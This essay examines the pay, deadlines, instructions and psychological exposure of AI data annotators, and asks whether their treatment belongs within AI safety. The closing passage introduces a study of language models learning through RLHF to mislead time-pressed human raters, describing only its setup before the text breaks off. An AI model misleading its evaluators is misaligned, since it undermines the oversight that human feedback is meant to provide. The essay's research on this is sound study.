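# Annotator working conditions, alignment quality and catastrophic risk

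## What annotators do for AI safety, and under what conditions

AI safety is research and engineering that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of it concerns catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Much of its everyday work concerns alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, for example by answering a medical question truthfully or refusing to help build a bomb. Developers can't write this behaviour into a language model line by line, so they train the model to behave this way, using very large numbers of human judgements that they pay for.

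The people who supply those judgements are annotators, in the broad sense of people paid by companies to label data, judge a model's outputs, write example answers or test a model. Their job titles include data labeller, AI trainer and search quality rater. Many earn little, work against a timer and can lose the job without warning, and some look at violent or abusive material all day. People disagree about whether this is a matter for AI safety or only for labour policy. Some who see it as a matter for AI safety argue that badly treated annotators produce worse safety data, and that the competition that worsens annotators' conditions also makes catastrophe more likely. Both are claims about cause and effect, so whether they hold depends largely on how annotators affect a model and how they work.

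### Where people enter the making of a model

A developer first trains the model on a vast body of unlabelled text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage, including a racist rant. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, the human labour comes in the later stages, when the developer turns this raw model into a product that answers questions.

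The best-known method for doing so is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps. First, annotators write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters (annotators who judge or compare outputs) mark which of two they think is better, a judgment called a preference label. The developer uses many of these labels to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict as a score what a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores each answer in a rater's place, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A rater's choice between two answers can therefore affect replies to questions that no rater ever read. However, the label doesn't record how the rater arrived at it,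 so a choice made after ten minutes of checking looks the same in the data as a ten-second guess.

Raters can have to catch quite specialised errors. An evaluator in Arkansas described a model that wrongly suggested ginkgo as a way to control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. The account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

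Safety labels are simpler in form. An annotator marks whether a text or image contains, for instance, child abuse or incitement to violence, and the developer uses the labels to build filters or to teach a model what to refuse. In May 2024, 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote an open letter to President Biden, which Privacy International quotes. They said their work, which included labelling for tools like ChatGPT, involved watching murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day and for less than $2 an hour.

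Writing rubrics is newer and usually pays better. A model can learn to program by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs, but no such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who list what makes an answer good, as Josh Dzieza found in a feature for The Verge, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of his subjects, whom he calls Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. She joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that brokers expert labour. They invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed detailed criteria for it. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked the result.

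Red-teamers try to make a model produce something harmful, wrong or biased so that the developer can fix the fault. Evaluators test a model's accuracy and politeness more generally. Katya did this kind of work on her next project, grading conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Such testing continues after release. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, explains that developers keep bringing people back to correct models because the models are used in new situations and their performance drifts.

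Only some annotation is safety work. Outlining pedestrians for a self-driving car, for example, does not affect how a chatbot answers a suicidal user. The annotators who do safety work include raters who compare answers for truth and harm, people who label dangerous material, red-teamers, and evaluators who check for harmful content. Some rubric writers do it too. A psychiatrist who writes clinical scenarios and grades a model's replies is doing safety work, while a copywriter who defines a good slogan mostly is not. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* reports that Mercor has advertised up to $350 an hour for the psychiatrist's kind of work, so safety work exists at both ends of the pay scale. Developers also use other models for some of the judging, which means they need fewer raters, but they still need some.

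### Who hires them

Few annotators work directly for the company whose model they train. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, mapped the supply chain in March 2026 for SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations. She found at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva had to rely on press reports, union statements and company publications, and she says the map is probably incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five companies. Both buy from Surge AI, a large supplier of training data, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

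The intermediaries differ in what they sell and whom they recruit. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital employ or contract staff and deliver their work to a client. Task platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Clickworker offer single tasks to a large pool of independent contractors, who are paid only if the client accepts the result. Brokers of expert labour, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier, recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and writers. Silva classes Mercor as a task platform, which is partly justified because its experts can also lose a project from one day to the next. Work can also pass through more than one intermediary. GlobalLogic, whose raters work on Google's products, hires some of them directly and others through at least seven subcontractors.

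Suppliers depend on their clients far more than their clients depend on them. Silva cites suppliers that draw between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single customer. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, an outsourcing firm that then earned about 30 per cent of its revenue from Google. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract for efficiency, and Silva reports no proof of another reason. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and shed at least 100 direct employees, but nobody outside the firm knows how many contractors lost work. In April 2026 Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant in Nairobi after Meta gave notice on a contract, as Arends (2026) reports in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*.

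Independent assessments of the suppliers are rare. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has rated four of Silva's 30 suppliers, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen told Silva that it has since raised its rates to at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI objected that Fairwork's scoring is too subjective and said its own safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages.

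### What they earn

Annotators' pay ranges from little more than a dollar an hour to several hundred dollars. One of the Sama workers, whom Arends calls Grace, earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax after more than ten years with the firm. She worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which comes to roughly $1.35 an hour if she worked five nights a week. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that the Brazilian average is below $2 an hour. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms at once, told AFP (2025) that she earns 5 to 25 US cents a task.

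The fullest figures for the United States come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample is not random, and workers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. AWU-CWA also has a stake in the findings because it organises these workers. However, the respondents named 28 employers, and their work included rating, writing and red-teaming. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the screen waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent got any pay for this time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour overall.

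Expert annotators work in a different labour market. According to Dagens PS, Mercor puts its own average rate at $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general, a figure Mercor compiled from job sites. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, a PYMNTS article citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialists in condensed matter physics $170. Most of these are advertised rates, which are a poor guide to earnings. One company promised data labellers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn reported rates as low as €3, according to Dagens PS. Advertised rates also vary widely between platforms. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform at $300 an hour and another at $24.

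### Time, instructions, security, exposure and support

Higher pay does not reliably come with improvements in other working conditions. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, independent contractors had a median wage of about $21 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but the contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. Only about 20 contractors reported a wage, so the gap is approximate. Anyone who claims that bad conditions reduce label quality needs to specify which condition is responsible.

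Time pressure is the working condition that most directly affects ratings. Of the respondents, 69 per cent had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. An Outlier worker had two-hour slots in which to make a model misbehave, and earned nothing for failed attempts. Well-paid experts face time pressure too. A communications specialist told Bianet that the client on her project, a leading AI lab, sharply cut the time per task, and that she and her colleagues lost their pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce then tripled, and her billable time fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over her final two weeks.

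Instructions include the guidelines for a task, the training for it, and the measures an employer uses to judge the work. Only 14 per cent of the American respondents found those measures completely clear, and 83 per cent said that at least once a month they received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. (The summary gives 87 per cent, but the breakdown adds up to 83.) A fact checker in Florida, who sees the instructions change several times in a row, guessed that poor instructions cause three-quarters of all bad or unusable work.

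Job security means being able to count on the work continuing. Mercor paused Katya's rubric project two days after she started and cancelled it within days, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the company closed another project, which paid thousands of workers $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16. Of the respondents to a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31 per cent had gone through a suspension, nearly always without pay. Joan Kinyua, who heads the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, told the AI Now Institute that some people work a full month, receive no pay and have nobody to complain to.

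Disturbing material can cause annotators lasting psychological harm. Seven in ten American respondents had received a consent form for sensitive content. Most could decline or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose the job if they refused, and one Telus worker expected to have no tasks at all after opting out. Sixty-two per cent had no mental health support from their employer, 22 per cent had teletherapy, and 1 per cent had a cap on the hours they spent with such content. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and psychological harm from disturbing material.

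Some annotators still like the work. Respondents valued working from home. A third reported a disability, and several said no ordinary workplace would suit them. Katya enjoyed working on her rubrics. Dagens PS reports that a doctor at Mercor said his hourly rate matches his pay as a physician.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can see very little of this. Developers usually do not name the data companies they use, according to Dias, who cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a score of what AI companies publish. Silva reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services had helped build their models. Non-disclosure agreements keep annotators from discussing their work, and many know too little to say much anyway. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Privacy International, drawing on a 2023 investigation, describes Kenyan annotators who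 worked on projects with code names like Pillbox Bratwurst without knowing what the data was for.

Even the size of the workforce is uncertain. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the makers of the largest models rely on tens of thousands of people, but say public data is not enough to determine the number. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of those people produce safety data, what they are paid, or how fast they work. Most research on working conditions therefore describes data workers in general, and applying it to the raters and red-teamers behind a particular model's safety training requires an inference. That inference is safer for time limits and job insecurity, which recur across firms and pay grades, than for pay.

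## The case for leaving production harms out of AI safety, and the objection to it

The case for leaving annotators' conditions to labour policy depends on distinguishing production harms from behaviour harms. A production harm is done to people in the making of an AI system, whatever the system later does. A behaviour harm results from what a system does or what people use it to do. One test, which sorts most cases, is whether the harm would still have happened if the developer had deleted the finished model before anybody used it. Annotators would still have had their unpaid waiting hours and nightmares, so those are production harms. A user harmed by bad medical advice would never have received it, so that is a behaviour harm. The test classifies harms by how they came about and doesn't measure how severe they are.

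Researchers draw this line in practice. Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, covered only the risks of "operating" such models and left out the harms of training them, including the working conditions of data annotators. They list this omission as a limitation and don't argue that the omitted harms matter less. But their classification of risks became influential. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, based its own classification on a later version, partly because it and its related papers were among the most cited works reviewed. That later version includes the environmental harm of running a model, though the original had left out the environmental harm of training one.

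### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer building a filter has a moderator read violent text all day, the text was written by a language model, and the work traumatises her. By the deletion test her trauma is a production harm, but it also looks like a behaviour harm because a model's output caused it. The classification depends on which system is meant. If the text came from a chatbot already on sale and her labels train a separate filter, her trauma is a behaviour harm of the chatbot and a production harm of the filter. If it came from the model she is helping to train, both definitions fit the same system. That case can reasonably be treated as a production harm, because the remedies (shorter shifts, counselling, a right to refuse) change the job and leave the model as it is. Still, someone who thinks safety covers all harmful outputs can't exclude her trauma just because she read them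 at work.

In the other case, a rater has five minutes to check an answer that needs twenty, and approves it. A user later follows the same bad advice and is hurt. Everyone agrees that safety researchers should care about the user's injury, which is a behaviour harm. The dispute is over whether they should also care about the deadline that caused it, which is a working condition and may not have harmed the rater at all. Safety researchers normally take an interest in anything that makes a model misbehave, including faulty data, so it is hard to see why they should exclude a deadline that produced the faulty data.

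*The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Miceli and Gebru, 2022) describes moderators at Sama in Kenya who worked on Meta's platforms. Surveillance software checked that they made each decision about violence in a video within 50 seconds, however long the video was. Time magazine suggested that this might explain why hate speech and incitement to violence stayed on Facebook in Ethiopia. That explanation is only a suggestion, and the comparison with raters is imperfect because a moderator's mistake takes effect at once, whereas a rater's mistake reaches users through a reward model that pools many people's choices.

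### The exclusion argument

According to the exclusion argument, production harms are real but should not be part of AI safety's work. The version below is a reconstruction from premises that people have defended separately, mostly without annotators in mind.

1. AI safety is concerned with very large harms that result from the behaviour of AI systems.
2. Production harms are smaller, and unions, courts and labour law already deal with them.
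3. AI safety has limited money, staff and attention.
4. Better working conditions for annotators would do little to prevent the very large harms.

Therefore AI safety should leave production harms to others.

The case contains two arguments. Premise 1 puts annotators outside the field by definition. The other three premises are about priorities, and they would count against spending on annotators even if the field had no such boundary. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because safety funders pay for many things that are not safety research, such as computing time. If treating raters better made catastrophe noticeably less likely, a funder with no interest in labour rights would have reason to pay for that too.

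The reasoning about priorities comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources and has strongly influenced AI safety. Its followers compare problems by scale (how much harm is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much extra effort would achieve).

Scale is the strongest part of the case. Suppose a research programme lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives in expectation. *What’s behind the AI boom?* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, puts the number of annotators in the millions too, but most of the harms they report fall well short of death. The weak point in the calculation is the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody knows how to measure.

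Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gave a blunt version of this view in 2023. When an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that machines replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Both remarks appear in *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by two critics, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, and neither was about annotators. Hinton's ranking of two threats does not imply that anyone should ignore the smaller one. Extinction would end every other problem, as Tegmark said, but people still have those problems while extinction is only a possibility.

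The claim that others already deal with production harms is weaker. Workers have won some improvements, such as the pay rise for Google's American raters, but the contract those raters worked under soon ended. US minimum-wage law also doesn't cover the many annotators who are independent contractors.

Researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, privacy and other social effects of AI, have mostly not taken on the problem of annotators' working conditions. In *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada (2020) complained that his own field paid "much less attention" to labour conditions than to the use of technology in policing and the justice system. Silva and Oduro later classified 4,226 ethics papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that only 58 (1.4 per cent) were mainly about labour and data work. Labour researchers publish elsewhere, so this figure understates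 how much attention the subject gets. But by the exclusion argument's own standard, neglect is a reason for safety researchers to work on the problem.

A defender of exclusion can argue that production harms are hard to fix because the United States is unlikely to impose its labour law on work outsourced to Nairobi. But the developers who buy the work could offer better terms for annotators without any new law, and their suppliers depend on them heavily.

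Definitions of the field only partly support premise 1. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety by whether a system operates as it ought to, and they include everything from immediate failures to threats to human existence. This definition restricts the cause of the harm but not its size. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, collect several definitions that also restrict size, including one from a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that describes the AI safety problem as a risk that humanity will not survive or will be permanently disempowered. For annotators, the restriction on cause matters more, because a field that studied only what systems do would exclude their working conditions, however bad they were.

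### Why the two fields are separate

Safety and ethics researchers have their own explanations for why they work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people. They trace ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and to a concern with present harms. They put flaws in production pipelines on the ethics side, which would make annotators' working conditions an ethics topic.

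They describe two complaints that keep the fields apart. One, which they call the Distraction Argument, is that AI safety's focus on unlikely but enormous risks takes talent, funding and attention from harms that people already suffer. The exclusion argument also starts from the premise that resources are limited but reaches the opposite conclusion, so the premise doesn't favour either side until someone compares the harms.

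The Scoping Argument is a complaint by engineers that the recommendations of ethics, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, are often too vague to build into a model. Despite its name, it differs from the exclusion argument because it doesn't concern how large a harm is or who should deal with it. It is also a poor objection to improving annotators' conditions, since "pay people for waiting time" and "allow twenty minutes for this task" are specific instructions.

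To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, but about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the two groups seem to share more topics than co-authors. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, though this is only slightly more than the 52.9 per cent found when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The co-authorship result is more useful here because, if safety researchers rarely work with people who study data work, they may leave annotators out simply because nobody has raised the subject.

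Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that the boundary between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake", and that safety researchers treat a harm as catastrophic when it would affect privileged people. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. None of 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

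These figures don't establish the charge. A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, even if it warned that AI could kill everyone. The definitions also assigned most work on social bias to ethics from the start. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add measures that don't depend on the labels, such as the vocabulary of each abstract. But they never measured how severe the harms were, so they can't rule out that severity influenced how work was divided between safety and ethics. A boundary with a bad history could still be justified if the premises about scale and priorities are true.

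However, one of their findings is hard for safety researchers to dismiss. Several papers showed that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, yet described these harms as a matter of ethics even though safety measures caused them. Something similar is true of annotators, although the study was about race and doesn't make the comparison. When a labeller in Nairobi watches child abuse so that a chatbot will refuse to describe it, the safety work itself injures her. Yet the study classifies labour as a category of ethics, with no counterpart among its 19 safety topics, adapted from the safety field's own research agendas.

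### Where the objection strikes

The inseparability objection is that excluding production harms from AI safety would weaken safety itself. Its three versions are objections to different premises.

The quality version of the objection is that premise 4 is false because better conditions would do more than a little to prevent catastrophe. On this view, underpaid, rushed or distressed annotators produce worse labels, worse labels produce worse models, and worse models make catastrophe more likely. All three claims must be true for the objection to refute premise 4. If worse models lead only to ordinary harms, such as bad advice about herbal supplements, the objection works only against someone who already accepts that safety covers those harms.

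The common-cause version also contradicts premise 4. It relies on racing, meaning competition in which developers give up care for speed because they fear being overtaken. On this view, the pressure that shortens safety testing also shortens the time a rater gets per task. But a shared cause doesn't mean that fixing one problem will fix the other, just as cream for a rash won't bring down a fever caused by the same infection. The argument also needs to establish either that slowing the race is the best way to protect annotators or that protecting them would itself slow the race.

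Williams and colleagues defend something close to the latter. They argue that companies would spread harmful technology more slowly if they were not allowed to exploit labour, and they want researchers to study harmful AI systems as "both causes and consequences" of unjust working conditions. An essay for the Social Science Research Council similarly blames present and future AI harms on "deliberate human decisions" by companies that put profit first. But these writers offer awkward support to anyone worried about catastrophe. Williams and colleagues regard talk of superintelligent machines as a distraction and are concerned with surveillance, injury and exploitation. Pursuing profit is also different from racing, since a company with no competitors could still underpay its annotators.

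### The definitional version

On the definitional version, premise 1 is false because a system made by injuring people is not safe. This is a stretch as a claim about the finished model, but more plausible as a claim about what the field of AI safety should cover. People call a bridge safe even if workers died building it, because they mean that it won't fall down. But they would also call the building site unsafe, and preventing deaths there is part of a safety engineer's job.

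Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest defence. They argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the "development and deployment" of AI systems. Including development means that harms to annotators count, and they mention in passing that a safety evaluation might look for harms to workers who process data. They focus mainly on topics such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

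Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, argues that engineers can design safety into whole systems but not into an AI model alone. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that narrow meanings of "safety", such as software that works as expected or resists hackers, give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". He also notices a change in the wording of European regulation. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, mostly used "safety" for the safety of people, but in December 2023 a European Parliament press release referred to making AI safe. One press release is weak evidence of a trend, but the distinction is useful because annotators are among the people whose safety might be at stake, and they are easy to forget if "safety" applies only to the machine.

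Harding and Kirk-Giannini have two arguments for the wide definition. One is that it explains what the field's research has in common. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because both were in its training text, so it would be odd to split them between two fields. This argument works well for bias but much less well for annotators. A labeller's trauma and a model's tendency to give bomb-making instructions have no obvious common mechanism. They would share one if bad working conditions also corrupted the model's training, or if racing caused both. So for annotators, this argument depends on the other two versions of the objection.

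The other argument is practical. A research community that considers only future catastrophes, instead of ranking projects by how much harm each would prevent, will miss good projects and leave some experts out of policy discussions. On this argument, the narrower focus also helps developers, who can talk about safety in the distant future while they resist regulation now.

The obvious reply is that broadening the definition of AI safety doesn't by itself change the field's priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that if work on catastrophic harms really does more good, it will still come first under their definition, although they suspect that it doesn't do more good. Someone could therefore accept the whole definitional version, drop premise 1, and still argue from scale and limited resources that annotators belong near the bottom of the list, in which case they would get nothing from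 being included in the field.

I think the reply is right about priorities but understates the effect of definitions. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the boundaries of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. People in a field can't rank a harm properly if none of them knows much about it. Definitions also affect what companies commit to. According to Silva and Oduro, leading developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. An injury to an annotator is none of these, so it is unlikely to trigger any step the frameworks require.

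Even the wide definition may not cover all of annotators' working conditions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini limit it to harm and exclude research that is mainly about justice or legitimate power. Trauma is clearly a harm, but low pay is harder to classify. A job at $2 an hour may be unfair and still leave a worker better off than her alternatives would. A critic could therefore accept that safety covers psychological injury but deny that it covers wages.

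A better defence of at least part of the definitional version treats it as a matter of duty. Doctors who run a drug trial have to protect their volunteers even if the drug might save a million people, and whether or not the volunteers are a neglected cause. In the same way, a developer that has people watch abuse for hours to make its model safer owes those people protection, whatever else its safety budget could buy. This duty is narrower than the slogan, because it falls on those who commission the work and does not require every safety researcher to campaign for labour rights. The exclusion argument does not rebut this duty, because its premises are about where limited resources do the most good, and they don't settle what a developer owes to the people it has put at risk.

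## Low pay, unclear instructions and short deadlines

The quality version of the inseparability objection starts from the claim that low pay, unclear instructions and short deadlines make raters judge worse. Many annotators believe this of their own work, but many people work carefully despite bad pay, and others are careless even in good conditions, so the claim needs testing. The best test is an experiment in which researchers give everyone the same task, change one condition for a randomly chosen group, and score the results against answers known to be correct. Such experiments support the claim fairly well for instructions but poorly for pay. Nearly all the evidence on deadlines, which may matter most, is indirect.

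### Clear rules and vague ones

The clearest result comes from *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2024). Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen recruited 307 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and asked them to mark the building entrances in the same 100 photographs as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not, with no time limit.

The researchers varied the instructions, using the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because drivers have to judge what counts as excessive. A third of the annotators got a standard, which said only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Another third got rules, which prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required ramps to have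 a handrail. The rest got incomplete rules, which mentioned steps and ramps but left out the two-centimetre allowance and the handrail. Half of the annotators could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which made six groups.

Annotators with the full rules marked 85.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 74.9 per cent for those with the standard. The bonus made much less difference, with 80.1 per cent correct among those who could earn it and 78.2 per cent among those who couldn't. The most accurate group had both the rules and the bonus and scored 86.7 per cent in the results, though the abstract gives 87.5. Laux and colleagues write that rules added 13 percentage points after allowing for age, education and experience. That is more than the unadjusted difference of 10.7 points, probably because their calculation used the logarithm of accuracy, in which case the 13 is a percentage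 of the lower score.

Annotators given incomplete rules scored 76.8 per cent, only about two points better than those given the one-sentence standard. A guideline can therefore be longer and look more precise without improving the labels much, if it omits the detail needed to decide hard cases.

Laux and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the comparison. They had labelled the photographs by the same rules that they gave to the rules group. If an annotator with the vague standard judged that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, the researchers would count her answer as wrong, although some wheelchair users might agree with her. So part of the gap reflects whether people knew the researchers' definition rather than how well they looked. Laux and colleagues reply that people who had the rules still made mistakes, and that everybody should apply the same definition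 of accessibility. That seems right for building codes. It is less convincing when a rater has to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user is kind, because a strict rule might produce agreement without better judgement.

Even so, a developer that has a definition of harm in mind and doesn't explain it will get labels based on raters' guesses, and those guesses can err in the same direction. On entrances with a barrier, annotators given the standard were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for those given the rules. Every group did well on entrances without a barrier. The vague instruction mainly led people to pass entrances they should have failed, and pooling many people's labels doesn't cancel out mistakes that they share.

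Written rules also have limits. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that could be recognised only by understanding the definitions, even though the definitions were printed on every screen. A rule about handrails works because anybody can see a handrail. Many judgements that matter for safety, such as whether a drug is suitable for a particular condition, are more like checking the emissions figures, because they require knowledge of the subject that a clearer guideline can't replace.

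Poor instructions are common. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier check of 56 language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk during one week of August 2021. Just over a quarter had instructions that were incomplete, vague or unrelated to the task. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed workers on the same platform, and 69 per cent said that when a question was confusing, it would have helped to know its purpose. One complained that clients give too few examples or only obvious ones. Developers that hide their identity and purpose from annotators, as Katya's client did, withhold information that most of these workers said would have helped.

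### Base pay, bonuses and fair pay

People who raise this objection usually mention low pay first, but the evidence that pay affects quality is comparatively weak. This is partly because "better pay" can mean a higher base rate, a bonus for accurate work, or a rate that workers consider fair, and researchers have mostly tested bonuses because they are cheap to vary.

Studies of crowd work (small online tasks open to large pools of people) disagree about whether higher base pay improves quality. According to Huynh and colleagues, some found that higher pay gave better data, one found that quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell, and others found that pay affected only the speed of the work. In one of this last group, a 2009 study, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts concluded that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. They suggested that people who earned more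 also came to think their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else. Beck and colleagues, reviewing more recent studies, also say that higher fixed payments don't consistently improve labels.

This counts against a simple version of the objection, in which a developer buys better labels by raising wages. However, most crowd-work experiments change what somebody earns for a few minutes of work, so they can't show what happens when a person lives on annotation for years at less than $2 an hour. Somebody in that position may work for several platforms at once, like Oskarina Fuentes, or through the night, like Grace, and might make more mistakes because she is tired. A higher wage might also keep experienced people from leaving, which such short experiments couldn't detect either.

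Laux and colleagues did not vary base pay either, so despite "higher pay" in its subtitle, their study tests only bonuses. They offered annotators an extra £3, two-thirds of the base payment, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right. An annotator who was right 80 per cent of the time would earn this about two times in three. The bonus raised accuracy by about two points, but within the separate groups the gain was statistically significant only among people who had the full rules. This makes sense, because extra effort helps most when people know what to look for.

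Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how many wrong figures people caught. The researchers suggest that it may have been too small, or that people didn't expect to win it. Another possibility is that participants were already doing their best and the task was hard because it required knowledge they didn't have, which a bonus can't provide. That fits with how often they missed errors about definitions.

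Fairness is harder to study because it depends on what workers expect. Huang and colleagues got usable answers from 148 workers, whose minimum acceptable rate averaged $13.72 an hour. Most said they chose their rate to match what they could earn elsewhere. Nearly three-quarters said a bonus would make them try harder, and about half said the same of higher pay. Some added that a bonus motivates them only if they trust the client to pay it. Workers also see low pay as a sign that a client may reject their work without a good reason and not pay for it.

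These people are reporting what they think they would do, and the experiments on bonuses suggest that people overestimate how much money changes their work. Fairness might still matter because it affects who accepts a task. If careful workers can find something better, a client who pays badly will be left with workers who can't, or with people who plan to click through as fast as possible. A laboratory experiment that recruits participants before varying their pay will miss this effect.

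Very high pay can cause the same problem. Huang and colleagues argue that it attracts spammers, and that honest workers then have to rush before others take all the tasks. They support this with a quote from one worker, so it is a reasonable suspicion rather than a measured result. Their own survey shows that decent pay isn't enough to keep spam out. They set the fee at a rate of $15 an hour and still had to discard 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete, although they had deliberately admitted workers with lower approval ratings than most researchers accept.

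There are good reasons to raise annotators' wages, but the claim that higher wages improve ratings is not yet well supported. The case is stronger for paying by the hour, or at least for the time a task really takes, because annotators then lose less pay by working carefully.

### Deadlines

A deadline limits what even a willing rater can check. On this point, safety researchers are most likely to mention the experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used small models that are now well out of date, but its results about human raters are still instructive.

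In one task, 35 evaluators each saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages, from a dataset called QuALITY, averaged about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a set of programming exercises. They could write and run their own tests.

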